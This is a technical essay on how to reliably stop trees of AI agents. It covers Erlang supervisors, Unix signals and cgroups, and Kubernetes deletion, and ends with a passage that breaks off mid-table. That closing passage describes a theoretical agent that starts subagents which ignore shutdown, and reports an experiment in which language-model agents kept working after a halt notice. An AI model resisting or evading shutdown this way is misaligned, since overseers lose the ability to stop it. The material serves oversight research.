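Often lead A finishes its task without anyone ordering a stop. Its process exits with reason `normal`, and its subagents keep running. OTP programs had a similar problem when a supervisor started for one piece of work sat idle after its children had finished. The Erlang/OTP proposal that addressed this describes several workarounds that were in use, none of them good.

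Since OTP 24, a supervisor can shut down automatically when children marked with the `significant` field end by themselves. With the setting `any_significant`, it shuts down when any one of these children does so. With `all_significant`, it shuts down when the last of them does. Either way, the supervisor stops the remaining children in the usual order and then ends. The child's code doesn't need the supervisor's pid or any other reference to a supervisor.

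For branch A, the programmer could combine these settings:

- Lead A is `transient` and significant, and its subagents are `temporary`.
- Branch supervisor A uses `one_for_all` and `any_significant`, and is itself `transient`.

When lead A finishes normally, the branch supervisor stops A1 and A2 and exits, and the root doesn't restart it. If lead A crashes, the branch supervisor stops both subagents and restarts only the lead, which begins without leftovers from its previous attempt. If A1 crashes, nothing else stops, because a `temporary` child is never restarted and so doesn't trigger the group strategy. If the branch supervisor were `permanent`, the root would restart the branch every time it finished.

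### When the supervisor itself is killed

A supervisor that receives `kill` ends immediately, without going through its list of children to stop them. A reply in *Supervision problem?*, another thread on the Elixir forum, explains that supervisors trap exits, so only a direct `kill` or a bug in the supervisor could have this effect. Each child then receives an exit signal with the reason `killed` through its link to the supervisor, which ends the child unless it traps exits.

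The others receive a message, and their response depends on who wrote their message loop. OTP supplies ready-made loops, called behaviours, for common kinds of process. A server built on `gen_server`, for instance, consists of functions that OTP's loop calls when messages arrive. When a process running one of these loops receives an exit message from its parent (the process that started it, here the supervisor), the loop calls the programmer's cleanup function, `terminate`, and the process ends with the reason it was given. A child supervisor follows the same rule and stops its own subtree in order before it ends.

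But no process is left to enforce the grace period. If an agent built on `gen_server` traps exits and is waiting inside one of its functions for a model's reply, its loop doesn't read the exit message until that function returns, however long that takes. In an ordinary stop, the supervisor would have killed the agent after five seconds.

Meanwhile, the level above may already have started a replacement. According to the forum reply, the new part of the tree conflicts with the old one, which is still shutting down, for instance because both need the same registered name. The conflict causes another failure, and once the failures exceed the restart limit, the application shuts down. In a tree of agents, two copies of lead A could work on the same files during the overlap. The reply recommends `kill` only for a process that has ignored every other signal, and particularly advises against using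 it on supervisors.

A programmer can also write the message loop by hand, which OTP calls a special process. If it traps exits, it needs its own clause for the parent's death:

```erlang
loop(Parent) ->
    receive
        {'EXIT', Parent, Reason} ->
            clean_up(),
            exit(Reason);
        Other ->
            log_unexpected(Other),
            loop(Parent)
    end.
```

Nine Nines' *The Erlanger Playbook* has a similar loop, with a comment that the first clause is "only required when trap_exit is enabled". Without the first clause, the exit message would match the second, and the process would log it as unexpected and continue.

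This omission is easy to overlook because an ordinary stop still ends the process. The process logs the `shutdown` message as unexpected and keeps running until the grace period ends, when its supervisor kills it and reports a shutdown error. An operator who doesn't read the logs will notice only a delay. But if someone kills the supervisor, the process becomes an orphan. An agent running in such a loop would keep calling its model and using its tools, and its pid would no longer be on any supervisor's list.

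## Signals, process groups and control groups in Unix

In Unix, ending a process leaves its children running, which is the opposite of what an Erlang link does. Under POSIX, the standard for Unix-like operating systems, the end of a process "does not directly terminate its children" (*_Exit(3p)*, POSIX Programmer's Manual). A special system process inherits them, whether the parent finished its work or a signal killed it.

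To stop an agent's command and every process it has started, an agent runtime has to act on a set of processes. Unix offers several kinds of set, which differ mainly in who decides which processes belong to them.

Suppose that subagent A2's shell command first starts a small cache server in the background and then runs a migration program, which writes to the database after 30 seconds:

```
agent runtime
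└── shell
    ├── migration program
    └── cache server
```

### Who adopts the orphans

A Unix process starts another by calling `fork`, which copies the caller. The copy then usually loads a different program. Every process has a numeric ID (PID) and a record of its parent's PID. If the operator kills only the shell, the kernel (the core of the operating system) gives both children a new parent. Historically, the new parent was init, the first process on the machine, with PID 1.

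On Linux, a process can also register as a subreaper for its descendants. Orphans then become children of the nearest such ancestor instead of init, according to the Linux manual pages' *pid_namespaces(7)*. An agent runtime that registers would get the migration program back as its own child and could still kill it. But adopting an orphan doesn't stop it, and registering doesn't help if the runtime itself has died.

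POSIX has two exceptions, in which the death of one process can indirectly end others. First, when the process that controls a terminal ends, the kernel sends the hang-up signal, SIGHUP, to the job in the terminal's foreground. Second, if a death cuts a group of processes off from the shell that managed it, and any of them is paused, the kernel sends the whole group SIGHUP and then a signal to continue, because the paused processes would otherwise wait forever. SIGHUP ends a process by default, but a program can ignore it. Agents on a server often run without a terminal, in which case the first exception does not apply.

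A dead process can also remain in the process list as a zombie, which runs no code, until its parent collects its exit status. A runtime that only checks whether a PID exists may therefore report a dead command as running.

### Signals that ask and a signal that forces

A signal is a numbered notice that the kernel delivers to a process, often at another process's request. Three signals matter most for stopping:

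| Signal | Usual origin | Default effect | Can a program handle, block or ignore it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGINT | Ctrl-C at the terminal | ends the process | yes |
| SIGTERM | a stop request, such as a plain `kill` command | ends the process | yes |
| SIGKILL | a forced stop | ends the process | no |

A program handles a signal by naming a function that runs when the signal arrives. For SIGTERM, that function might save a file and exit, or it might do nothing. A program can also block a signal, which then waits until the program unblocks it. Signals such as SIGTERM and SIGINT don't queue, according to the Linux manual page *signal(7)*. If the operator presses Ctrl-C five times while a program is blocking SIGINT, the program receives it once.

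New processes inherit some of these settings. If the agent runtime ignores SIGINT so that a stray Ctrl-C can't end it, the shell and the migration program start out ignoring SIGINT too. If the runtime instead protects itself by handling SIGINT, the signal returns to its default effect when each new process loads its own program, so Ctrl-C can still end the commands.

No process can block or ignore SIGKILL, but a process may take a long time to die after receiving it. When a process reads from a disk or a network file server, the kernel may put it into uninterruptible sleep until the data arrives. A SIGKILL sent during this sleep stays pending until the process wakes. Linux lets fatal signals interrupt some of these waits, but not all. If the file server is down, the process can remain for hours, even though `kill` reported success as soon as the kernel accepted the signal.

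The process runs none of its own code while it sleeps, and the pending SIGKILL ends it before it can run any more. It therefore cannot begin a new action, but a write it has already requested may still go through. POSIX has a similar rule for asynchronous input and output, which a program starts without waiting for the result. Any asynchronous operation the system doesn't cancel completes as if the process had not yet exited.

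### Process groups and sessions

A process group, or job, is typically the set of processes that a shell starts for one command line. A session is a set of process groups that share a terminal. Both exist so that shells can manage jobs, according to the Linux manual page *credentials(7)*. A new process inherits its parent's group and session, and one call can signal a whole group. Ctrl-C sends SIGINT only to the terminal's foreground group.

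Whether Ctrl-C reaches A2's command depends on how the runtime started it. If the command shares the runtime's process group, both receive SIGINT. But a runtime may give each command its own group so that it can kill the command without killing itself. Ctrl-C then reaches only the runtime, which has to signal the command's group. If it doesn't, the command keeps running. This could explain why Joshi's 30-second command continued after his Ctrl-C, though other faults could have the same result.

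A process group covers one job in a shell. The parent process usually sets a new process's group, but the new process can change it. Background services routinely start their own session so that they keep running after someone closes the terminal. The cache server does this, which also puts it in a new process group, so a signal to the command's group no longer reaches it. If the process that launched the server has exited, following parent PIDs down from the shell doesn't find it either.

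### A signal when the parent dies

Linux has a mechanism that looks more like an Erlang link. A process can have the kernel send it any signal, including SIGKILL, when its parent dies. In practice, the runtime's code sets this up in the copied process just before loading the shell there. The setting works in one direction, so the child's death doesn't affect the parent.

The Linux manual pages' *PR_SET_PDEATHSIG(2const)* lists further limits. The setting belongs to the child, which can clear it. A process created by `fork` doesn't inherit it, so if the runtime dies, the shell receives the signal but the migration program doesn't. If the parent dies before the child makes the request, the child gets no signal unless a subreaper adopts it and later dies too. Erlang closed the same gap between creating a process and linking to it with `spawn_link`.

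The "parent" here is the thread (one of several strands of execution within a process) that created the child, not the whole process. If a runtime starts a command from a short-lived thread, the command may receive the signal when that thread ends, while the runtime is still healthy. And because the signal is sent only when the parent dies, an operator can't use it to end one command and keep the runtime.

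### PID namespaces

A PID namespace is a set of processes with its own numbering, which starts at 1. Linux containers use these namespaces to look like separate machines. Process 1 is the namespace's init. When it ends, the kernel sends SIGKILL to every other process in the namespace, and any later attempt to start a process there fails.

A process stays in the namespace where the kernel created it. It can have its future children start in a namespace further down the tree, but not further up. Starting a new session doesn't change the namespace, so the cache server remains inside. Namespaces can nest up to 32 levels deep, so a runtime could give each branch of agents its own namespace and end an outer namespace together with those inside it.

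Unlike a linked Erlang process, a namespace's init ends the other processes in the namespace even when it finishes normally. If A2's shell is the init, the cache server dies as soon as the shell's script finishes. This prevents leftover processes, but it would also end a server that A2's next command was supposed to use.

A runtime also has to kill the right process. The Linux command `unshare` can start a program in a new namespace but stays outside it. An example in the command's manual, as packaged by Debian (2026), shows that killing `unshare` leaves the namespace's processes running unless the user started `unshare` with the option `--kill-child`.

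An init also receives only signals it has a handler for, except for a SIGKILL or SIGSTOP (a pause that programs can't block) sent from an ancestor namespace. Processes inside the namespace therefore can't kill their own init by accident. But if the init has no handler for SIGTERM, a request to stop has no effect, and the sender waits out the whole grace period for nothing.

### Control groups

A control group, or cgroup, is a set of processes among which Linux divides memory, processor time and other resources. *A "kill" button for control groups* (Corbet, 2021) noted that control groups rarely act on processes directly. Kernel developers were then discussing an exception, the "kill" button of the title, which is now part of the kernel. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's own documentation, which its developers keep up to date, describes how it works.

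Cgroups form a tree, which appears as directories in the file system, and each process belongs to exactly one cgroup. Writing `1` to a cgroup's `cgroup.kill` file sends SIGKILL to every process in that cgroup and in all the cgroups below it.

A new process starts in its parent's cgroup and stays there even if it joins another session. To move a process, a user without administrator rights needs write access to the process lists of both the destination cgroup and the nearest common ancestor of the old and new cgroups. If A2's commands run under an account that can't write to the process list of any cgroup above A2's own, all their descendants can still be killed through that cgroup's kill file. This protection doesn't hold if the commands run with administrator rights.

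For the seven agents, a runtime could create one cgroup for the run, one inside it for each branch, and one inside those for each agent:

```
run
├── orchestrator
├── branch-a
│   ├── lead-a
│   ├── a1
│   └── a2        (also the shell, migration program and cache server)
└── branch-b
    ├── lead-b
    ├── b1
    └── b2
```

Writing to the kill file of `branch-a` ends lead A, its two subagents and A2's command. Writing to the kill file of `run` ends everything. Cgroups keep the branches, unlike OTP's single flat group of seven agents, and still stop the processes quickly because the kernel sends SIGKILL to all of them without waiting for each to exit. However, no process gets time to clean up.

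This layout requires each agent to run in its own operating-system process. A kill always ends a whole process, including all its threads. Brauner (2021) introduced the kill file and made the kernel reject it for cgroups that hold individual threads. If all seven agents share one process, the operator can't use a cgroup to end only branch A's agents. A2's shell command is still a separate process, so the runtime can at least put each command in its own cgroup.

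A runtime can also use cgroups to confirm a stop. Each cgroup below the root has a field called `populated`, which is 1 while that cgroup or any cgroup below it contains a live process, and 0 otherwise. The kernel notifies programs that are watching the field when its value changes, so a runtime could wait for 0 before displaying "Stopped". A process stuck in uninterruptible sleep would keep the value at 1.

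Assuming that none of its three processes handles or ignores SIGINT, A2's command responds to the various stops as follows:

| Stop | Shell | Migration program | Cache server |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGKILL to the shell alone | ends | runs on | runs on |
| Ctrl-C, with the command in the runtime's foreground group | ends | ends | runs on |
| Ctrl-C, with the command in its own group and no help from the runtime | runs on | runs on | runs on |
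| SIGKILL to the command's group | ends | ends | runs on |
| Death of the runtime, with SIGKILL as the shell's parent-death signal | ends | runs on | runs on |
| SIGKILL to the init of the command's PID namespace | ends | ends | ends |
| `cgroup.kill` for A2 | ends | ends | ends |

Even the last two stops cover only processes that descend from a member of the namespace or cgroup. If A2's command uses a container service already running on the machine to start a container, that service becomes the parent of the container's processes. They then belong to neither A2's namespace nor its cgroup, and the runtime has to stop them through the service.

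### Killing processes while they start others

Before the kill file existed, a program ended a whole cgroup by reading the list of its PIDs and killing the processes one by one. In *Systemd vs. Docker*, wahern (2016), a commenter on the Linux news site LWN, pointed out that a process on the list may end before the program reaches it, and the kernel may give its PID to an unrelated process outside the cgroup, which then receives the SIGKILL. Linux has since added a way to signal a process through a fixed reference instead of its PID.

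Even with the fixed reference, a process may fork after the program reads the list but before the program kills it, and the child won't be on the list. The program can keep rereading the list and killing processes until the cgroup is empty, but a command that keeps starting new processes may start them faster than the program can kill them.

The kill file moves this work into the kernel, which can coordinate killing with forking. In the first version, the kernel set a flag on the cgroup, sent SIGKILL to each process on the list and then cleared the flag. A forking process checked for a pending SIGKILL before it committed to the fork, and its child checked the flag when it joined the list. Either the parent would die before forking or the flag would still be set when the child joined.

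In January 2025, as Butt recounts, Heo was reading this code and wondered whether a child could slip through. It could, if the steps fell in this order:

| Order | Fork | Kill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The parent finds no pending SIGKILL and commits to the fork | |
| 2 | | The kernel sets the flag |
| 3 | | It sends SIGKILL to every process on the list, including the parent |
| 4 | | It clears the flag |
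| 5 | The child joins the list and finds no flag | |

The parent dies and the child survives. The window in which this can happen is small, but it had existed since kernel 5.14, more than three years earlier.

The fix by Butt (2025) gives each cgroup a number that increases with every kill. The kernel records this number near the start of a fork and checks it again at the end. If it has changed, the kernel kills the new child. A lock that made forks and kills wait for each other would also have worked, but Butt considered it heavy-handed. The lock could have delayed `cgroup.kill`, which administrators usually need in an emergency such as a memory shortage.

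Koutný (2025) observed in a discussion of the bug on the kernel's mailing list that freezing a cgroup shouldn't let a child escape in this way. Writing `1` to the file `cgroup.freeze` pauses all the processes in the cgroup and in the cgroups below it. The freeze flag stays set until someone clears it, so it also applies to a child that arrives late.

An agent runtime has the same window if it starts a subagent while it is stopping the agents in its record. The new subagent can escape if the runtime relies on a flag that it clears after the last kill. A permanent mark on the run prevents this, provided that each new subagent checks for the mark after it joins the record. The cgroup's kill file leaves no such mark, so the cgroup accepts new processes again once the kill is over, whereas a PID namespace stays closed after its init dies.

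Freezing is also useful when an operator isn't sure a stop is necessary. They could freeze the seven agents, read their transcripts, and then either let them continue or kill them, since SIGKILL works on frozen processes. A freeze can take some time, especially if a process is waiting inside the kernel. The kernel sets a field called `frozen` to 1 when all the processes have stopped. B1's remote job would keep running throughout.

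### What systemd does when it stops a service

The kill file can send only SIGKILL, so a stop with a grace period needs another program to ask the processes to exit first. On most Linux distributions, systemd, which starts and manages services, does this. It places each service in its own cgroup. Corbet (2021) objected during the review of the kill file that somebody would eventually want to send another signal, which an earlier version by Brauner, called `cgroup.signal`, had allowed for.

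According to the Linux manual pages' *systemd.kill(5)*, systemd normally sends SIGTERM, waits for a configurable time and then sends SIGKILL to whatever is left. Right after SIGTERM it also sends a signal to continue, so that paused processes can shut down cleanly. The `KillMode` setting controls which processes receive the two stop signals. If the agent runtime is the main process of a service, the four modes have these effects:

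| `KillMode` | Agent runtime | A2's shell, migration program and cache server |
|---|---|---|
| `control-group` (default) | SIGTERM, then SIGKILL after the timeout | the same |
| `mixed` | SIGTERM, then SIGKILL after the timeout | SIGKILL once the runtime has exited, or after the timeout |
| `process` | SIGTERM, then SIGKILL after the timeout | no signal |
| `none` | no signal, only the service's own stop command if it has one | no signal |

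The manual advises against `process` and strongly against `none`, because both let processes keep running after systemd marks their service as stopped. With `process`, the migration program would still write to the database.

In systemd's default mode, all the processes receive SIGTERM together and share one timeout. Seven agents that ignored SIGTERM would delay the stop by one timeout, not seven as in OTP's sequential shutdown. But systemd doesn't prevent new processes from starting before the timeout ends. If the runtime is slow to exit, an agent may rerun a shell command that has just died. The new shell joins the service's cgroup, so the final SIGKILL still ends it, but it may have done some work by then.

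The `mixed` mode avoids this problem because only the runtime receives the first signal. The runtime can then refuse new work, end its commands in a suitable order and exit, after which systemd kills any remaining processes. But the commands receive no signal until the runtime acts. If A2's migration program has 10 seconds left to run and the runtime spends the first 15 saving transcripts, the program writes to the database before any signal reaches it. A runtime in this mode should therefore stop its commands before it saves its own records.

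## Pod termination and cascading deletion in Kubernetes

A cgroup or PID namespace covers processes on one machine. Kubernetes runs containers on a cluster of machines, so it has to stop programs it can reach only over a network. Each machine is called a node, and a pod is a group of one or more containers that run together on one node. The Kubernetes API server stores a record, called an object, for every pod and everything else Kubernetes manages.

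Programs called controllers compare these records with the state of the cluster and correct any difference. Kubernetes' *Controllers* gives the example of a thermostat, which switches equipment on or off until the room reaches the temperature someone has set. An operator who deletes a pod likewise changes a record, and the kubelet, a program on the pod's node, then stops the pod's containers. Meanwhile, a controller called the garbage collector uses ownership records to find and delete the objects that belonged to the deleted object.

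### From the deletion request to SIGKILL

Suppose that subagent A2 has a pod to itself. The agent runtime is process 1 in the container, and A2's shell command runs beside it. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*, a deletion goes through these steps:

1. The API server marks the pod as terminating and records its grace period, 30 seconds by default.
2. The kubelet detects the mark and runs the pre-stop hook, if the pod has one. This is a command or web request that a programmer has set up to run before the container stops.
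3. Once the hook has finished, process 1 in each container receives SIGTERM.
4. When the grace period ends, every process still running in the pod receives SIGKILL.
5. The kubelet confirms that the pod has ended, and the API server removes the record.

The countdown starts before the hook, so the hook and the program share the 30 seconds. Say the hook takes 20 seconds to copy logs, the agent runtime needs 15 seconds after SIGTERM to save its transcripts, and A2's migration program is 25 seconds away from writing to the database:

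| Time | Pre-stop hook | Agent runtime | Migration program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | starts | works as usual | runs |
| 20 s | finishes | receives SIGTERM and starts saving | runs on, without a signal |
| 25 s | – | still saving | writes to the database and exits |
| 30 s | – | receives SIGKILL, 5 seconds too early | – |

The hook leaves the agent runtime only 10 seconds. Kubernetes' *Container Lifecycle Hooks* gives a similar example, in which a 55-second hook followed by a 10-second shutdown exceeds a 60-second grace period.

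A longer grace period would save A2's transcripts, but it wouldn't prevent the database write. The agent runtime receives no signal for the first 20 seconds, so the agent keeps calling its model. Kubernetes stops sending regular network traffic to a terminating pod, but this doesn't affect an agent that fetches its own work. Since a hook command runs inside the container, the hook could end the shell command as its first action. The operator can also shorten the grace period in the delete command. If the period were 5 seconds, the hook would still be running when it ended. Kubernetes would then extend the period once, by 2 seconds, and send SIGKILL after about 7 seconds in total.

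Stopping a pod can take longer than the grace period. If the kubelet restarts while waiting for the containers to end, the full period starts again. The preStop hook may then run a second time, so it should be safe to repeat.

Kubernetes normally sends SIGTERM to the containers in a pod in an arbitrary order, but it stops sidecars, which are helper containers, after the main containers and in the reverse of the order in which the pod lists them. A sidecar that logs an agent's actions can therefore keep logging until the agent has ended. If the agent uses up the whole grace period, though, the sidecars get only a short time to shut down.

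### Deletion through owner references

An owner reference is a field in an object's record that identifies the object's owner by name and unique identifier (UID). Kubernetes' *Owners and Dependents* explains that Kubernetes fills in this field for pods that its controllers create. An agent runtime that creates pods directly has to write the references itself. It should do so in the request that creates the pod, to avoid the gap between creation and linking that `spawn_link` closes in Erlang.

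A new lead A that replaces an old one under the same name has a different UID, so it doesn't own the old lead's subagents. Owner and dependent must also be in the same Kubernetes namespace, a named division of the cluster unrelated to PID namespaces. The garbage collector treats an owner in another namespace as absent, so it can delete a subagent whose owner is still running.

Unlike an Erlang link, an owner reference works in one direction. In the worked examples in Kubernetes' *Using Finalizers to Control Deletion* (2021), deleting the child leaves the parent in place, while deleting the parent also deletes the child. Whoever deletes the parent can choose one of three policies:

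| Policy | Owner's record | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| Background (default) | goes first | the garbage collector deletes them afterwards |
| Foreground | stays, marked for deletion, until the dependents have gone | the garbage collector deletes them first |
| Orphan | goes | stay |

Under the background policy, an owner can disappear while its dependents are still running. The owner's disappearance is better evidence that they have ended under the foreground policy, but Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection* describes a gap in it. The owner's deletion waits only for dependents that carry a blocking flag and appear in the garbage collector's own copy of the records, which may lack objects created during the deletion. If lead A starts a subagent at the last moment, lead A's record may disappear while the subagent is running. The garbage collector can still delete the subagent when it finds that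 the owner is missing, but by then the operator may have concluded that the branch has stopped.

Kubernetes starts a cascading deletion when the owner's record is deleted, not when its process ends. If lead A finishes its task, its pod's record stays in the cluster with the status `Succeeded`, and its subagents keep running. Erlang processes also keep running when a process linked to them exits with the reason `normal`. Kubernetes stops the subagents only after a person or a cleanup controller deletes lead A's record, which may be much later.

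This rule can also make a stop slow. Suppose each of the seven agents has its own pod, each parent's pod owns its children's pods, and every agent uses its full 30-second grace period. Under the background policy, the leads are not told to stop until the orchestrator's record is gone, which happens only after its containers have ended. The orchestrator therefore ends at 30 seconds, the leads at 60 and the subagents at 90.

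A runtime can avoid these waits by making the owners objects that don't run anything. The 2021 examples use ConfigMaps, which only hold settings:

```
run (ConfigMap)
├── orchestrator (pod)
├── branch A (ConfigMap)
│   ├── lead A (pod)
│   ├── subagent A1 (pod)
│   └── subagent A2 (pod)
└── branch B (ConfigMap)
    ├── lead B (pod)
    ├── subagent B1 (pod)
    └── subagent B2 (pod)
```

Deleting the top ConfigMap removes it immediately. The garbage collector then works down the tree without waiting for any program to finish, so all seven grace periods run at nearly the same time and the whole stop takes a little over 30 seconds. The operator can stop only lead A and its subagents by deleting the ConfigMap for branch A. The ConfigMaps take the place of the supervisors in the Erlang version, but they don't restart anything.

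### Finalizers

A finalizer is a key in an object's record that prevents the API server from removing the record. When someone deletes an object that has finalizers, the server marks it for deletion and returns HTTP status 202 (Accepted). The controller responsible for each key cleans up and then removes its key. The server removes the object when no keys are left.

For B1's remote job, a runtime could put a finalizer on B1's pod and run a small controller that cancels the job before removing the finalizer. The kubelet would still end B1's containers in the usual way, but the pod's record would remain as a sign that the job might still be running. The runtime has to add the finalizer before anyone deletes the pod, because Kubernetes' *Finalizers* rules out adding one afterward. A deletion also can't be cancelled once it has begun.

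If no controller handles a key, the object stays indefinitely. In one of the 2021 examples, Kubernetes' command-line tool, `kubectl`, printed "deleted" for a ConfigMap with such a key, although the ConfigMap still existed. In a tree of objects, one unhandled key can leave the deletion half finished. An operator can remove the key by hand, but the cleanup it was meant to ensure may then never happen. In B1's case, the record would disappear while the remote job kept running.

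### Why a deleted pod comes back

If an operator kills only the agent runtime inside A2's container, the kubelet normally restarts the container, because the default restart policy is `Always`. After repeated crashes, it waits 10 seconds before restarting, then 20, then 40, up to five minutes. The delay resets once the container has run for ten minutes without problems. An OTP supervisor shuts down when it exceeds its restart limit, whereas the kubelet keeps restarting the container, only less often. An agent that resends an e-mail at every start could still do so about 12 times an hour at the maximum delay.

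Deleting the pod doesn't help if a controller is set to keep a certain number of pods running. The usual controller is a ReplicaSet, which the Kubernetes documentation page *ReplicaSet* compares to a process supervisor that works across several nodes. Suppose the four subagents are identical pods under a ReplicaSet configured to keep four running. When the operator deletes one, leaving three, the ReplicaSet creates another.

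A ReplicaSet may start a replacement pod before the old one has ended, because it no longer counts a pod that is shutting down. Two copies of a subagent could then be working on the same files for up to the length of the grace period, which is 30 seconds by default. An OTP supervisor avoids this overlap when it restarts a group of processes.

To keep the subagents stopped, the operator has to change the desired number or delete the ReplicaSet that owns them. Setting the number to zero ends all four subagents and keeps the configuration for later. Deleting the ReplicaSet ends them through their owner references. A ReplicaSet usually belongs to a Deployment, which manages it and its settings, so the operator should change or delete the Deployment instead.

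Neither change stops one particular subagent. If the operator lowers the number from four to three, the ReplicaSet selects the pod to delete. It starts with pods that haven't started yet, then those with the lowest "deletion cost", which users can set but Kubernetes doesn't guarantee to follow. It then compares how many replicas share a node and how old each pod is, and breaks any remaining tie at random. Agents with separate tasks are therefore easier to stop individually if each runs as its own Job, the Kubernetes controller for pods that should finish by themselves. Deleting an agent's Job stops only that agent.

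The orphan policy lets an operator prevent replacements before choosing which pods to stop. Deleting the ReplicaSet with this policy leaves its pods running, and the operator can then end them one by one. This works only if nothing above the ReplicaSet recreates it.

### When the node can't be reached

Suppose lead B's node loses its network connection, and the operator then deletes lead B's pod. The API server marks the pod's record for deletion, but the kubelet on that node can't read the mark. The operator therefore can't tell whether lead B is still running, just as after Erlang's `noconnection` signal.

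Kubernetes also marks pods for deletion without an order from the operator if it loses contact with their node for longer than a set timeout. OpenShift's *Understanding taints and tolerations*, part of the manual for an older version of Red Hat's Kubernetes product, gives a default of five minutes. Kubernetes may also set the status of these pods to `Failed`, which normally means that all their containers have terminated, but it can't confirm this while the node is disconnected.

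The pod's record can then disappear in three ways, according to Kubernetes' *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods*. The node may reconnect, and its kubelet then ends the pod and removes the record. An administrator or a controller may delete the node's record. Or the operator may force-delete the pod, which removes its record immediately, without confirmation from the kubelet. The containers may keep running indefinitely.

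A forced deletion also frees the pod's name, so a controller can start a second lead B while the first is still running. This is most dangerous for a StatefulSet, a controller that gives pods fixed identities and is meant to run at most one pod per identity. Without a forced deletion, a StatefulSet waits, possibly forever, before creating a replacement. A ReplicaSet doesn't wait, because it has already stopped counting the old pod. A StatefulSet is safer for an agent that must never have two copies running at once, but the agent's work stops until someone resolves the problem.

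Storage raises the same problem. If a pod's deletion hasn't succeeded after six minutes and its node is unhealthy, Kubernetes by default detaches the pod's storage volumes by force. According to Kubernetes' *Node Shutdowns*, this can corrupt data if a program on the node is still using the volumes. An administrator who knows the node is off can instead mark it as out of service. Kubernetes then force-deletes the node's pods, except those with an exemption, and immediately detaches their volumes. According to Kubernetes' *KEP-2268*, the design document for this feature, a person has to check the machine first because Kubernetes has no good way to tell a dead node from one that is restarting. The document leaves network failures for later work.

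Fencing provides the missing proof that the old containers have stopped, because it acts on the machine instead of its record. OpenShift's *kubernetes self remediation aka poison pill* defines it as bringing the node into a safe state, after which its work can start elsewhere without the risk of a second copy. Cutting the node's power would do this. The tool described in *Fencing implementation for Kubernetes* kills the failed node before clearing its records. In the reverse order, a replacement could start while the old container was still running, which is the same risk that a forced deletion carries.

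Fencing requires a way to reach the machine when the ordinary network has failed, such as a separately connected power switch. It also stops everything else running on the node, including agents unrelated to the faulty run.

### Grace periods inside grace periods

Now put all seven agents in a single pod, as Erlang processes under the three supervisors from the earlier tree, with the Erlang virtual machine as process 1. When SIGTERM reaches the virtual machine, it stops its applications by default, and the top supervisor of each application stops its subtree. The pod's countdown continues throughout. The supervisors can finish only if

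pod grace period > time for the hook + longest time for the Erlang shutdown.

If all seven agents ignore the request to stop, the sequential Erlang shutdown takes 35 seconds. Together with the 20-second hook that makes 55 seconds, far more than the default of 30:

| Pod grace period | Hook | Time left for Erlang | Agents asked to stop before SIGKILL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 20 s | 10 s | B2 and B1 |
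| 30 s | none | 30 s | all except the orchestrator |
| 60 s | 20 s | 40 s | all seven |

In the first case, the orchestrator and four other agents work normally until SIGKILL ends the virtual machine and everything in it. The stop succeeds despite the short grace period because no agent survives, but those five agents get no chance to save their work or release a lock.

A similar mismatch can occur within the virtual machine. On the Elixir forum, losvedir posted logs from December 2023 that contained messages, about seven seconds after SIGTERM, showing that processes' supervisor had been killed. losvedir suspected that the cause was a worker with a five-second shutdown limit and slower supervisors below it. In that case, OTP's practice of giving child supervisors unlimited time wouldn't have protected them, because the process above them counted as a worker. Nobody in the thread confirmed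 this explanation.

A node shutdown can also cut a pod's grace period short. Administrators can have the node delay its shutdown so that pods can stop properly, but this feature is off until they set the times. In Kubernetes' example, the node waits 30 seconds and reserves the last 10 for critical pods, which leaves 20 for ordinary ones. A pod that relies on a 60-second grace period would get only those 20 seconds, and the 20-second hook would use them all. The kubelet refuses new pods as soon as it detects the shutdown, so an agent can't start a replacement on that node while other agents are stopping.

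## Stops that depend on the model

Erlang, Unix and Kubernetes can all force a program to end if it ignores requests to stop. A stop order relayed through language models has no such fallback, so it works only if each model obeys it and passes it on.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) described this problem before anyone ran hierarchies of language-model agents. A corrigible AI system, as the paper defines it, tolerates and preferably assists its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off. It must also preserve their ability to shut it down as it creates new subsystems, so any agents it creates must be corrigible too. An orchestrator must therefore stop when told to and start only leads that will also stop, and those leads must start only subagents that will stop.

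### An agent that stops and leaves its subagents running

Soares and colleagues tried to write these conditions into the goals of an idealised agent, one that always picks the action with the highest expected score. One score, *U_N*, rates its normal work. Another, *U_S*, rates how well it shuts down, and gives low marks if its subagents keep running. If the agent expected a higher score with the shutdown button pressed than without, it would have a reason to get the button pressed, and in the opposite case a reason to prevent it. A technique called utility indifference removes the difference with a correction, *f*:

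```
nobody presses the button:   U = U_N
somebody presses it:         U = U_S + f(a)

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]
```

Here *a* is what the agent does before it learns whether anyone will press the button, and *E* is the expected value. An agent with this goal does shut down when someone presses the button. But the correction also repays it for any damage it has done to its own ability to shut down. Suppose the orchestrator can start subagents that obey stops or, with slightly less effort, subagents that ignore them:

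| | Subagents obey stops | Subagents ignore stops |
|---|---|---|
| *U_N* if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
| *U_S* if somebody presses | 10 | −1,000 |
| Correction *f* | 99 − 10 = 89 | 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 |
| Total if somebody presses | 99 | 100 |

The orchestrator starts the subagents that ignore stops because doing so gains it one point. Soares and colleagues prove that it would do so however small the gain and however large the loss under *U_S*. Requiring the agent to keep shutdown possible above all else isn't a solution either, because it might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

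The proof is about a toy model, and nobody writes a language model's goals as a formula like this. But it shows that an agent can stop reliably and still have no reason to keep its subagents stoppable. Tests of whether a model obeys a stop are therefore weak evidence of whether it will pass a stop on to its subagents.

An agent hierarchy can meet the requirement on subsystems by disposition, where each model chooses to stop and relay the order, or by structure, where the runtime can end every agent it starts, whatever the models choose. Structure covers only agents that start through the runtime. If lead B can rent a server and run another agent there, the operator again depends on lead B's disposition to stop that agent.

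### Halts in the middle of a task

For *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam gave agents a harmless job on a server: report its disk space, memory, load and busiest processes. After an agent's first or second command, a notice told it to issue no further commands, report what it had done and return control to its operator. The notice appeared either at the end of a command's output or as a message in the conversation. The two OpenAI models in the main experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, date from 2024. A later experiment repeated the set-up with Gemini 2.5 Flash and, for comparison, GPT-4o-mini:

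| Model | Where the halt appeared | Mentioned the halt | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | conversation | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini, repeated | command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
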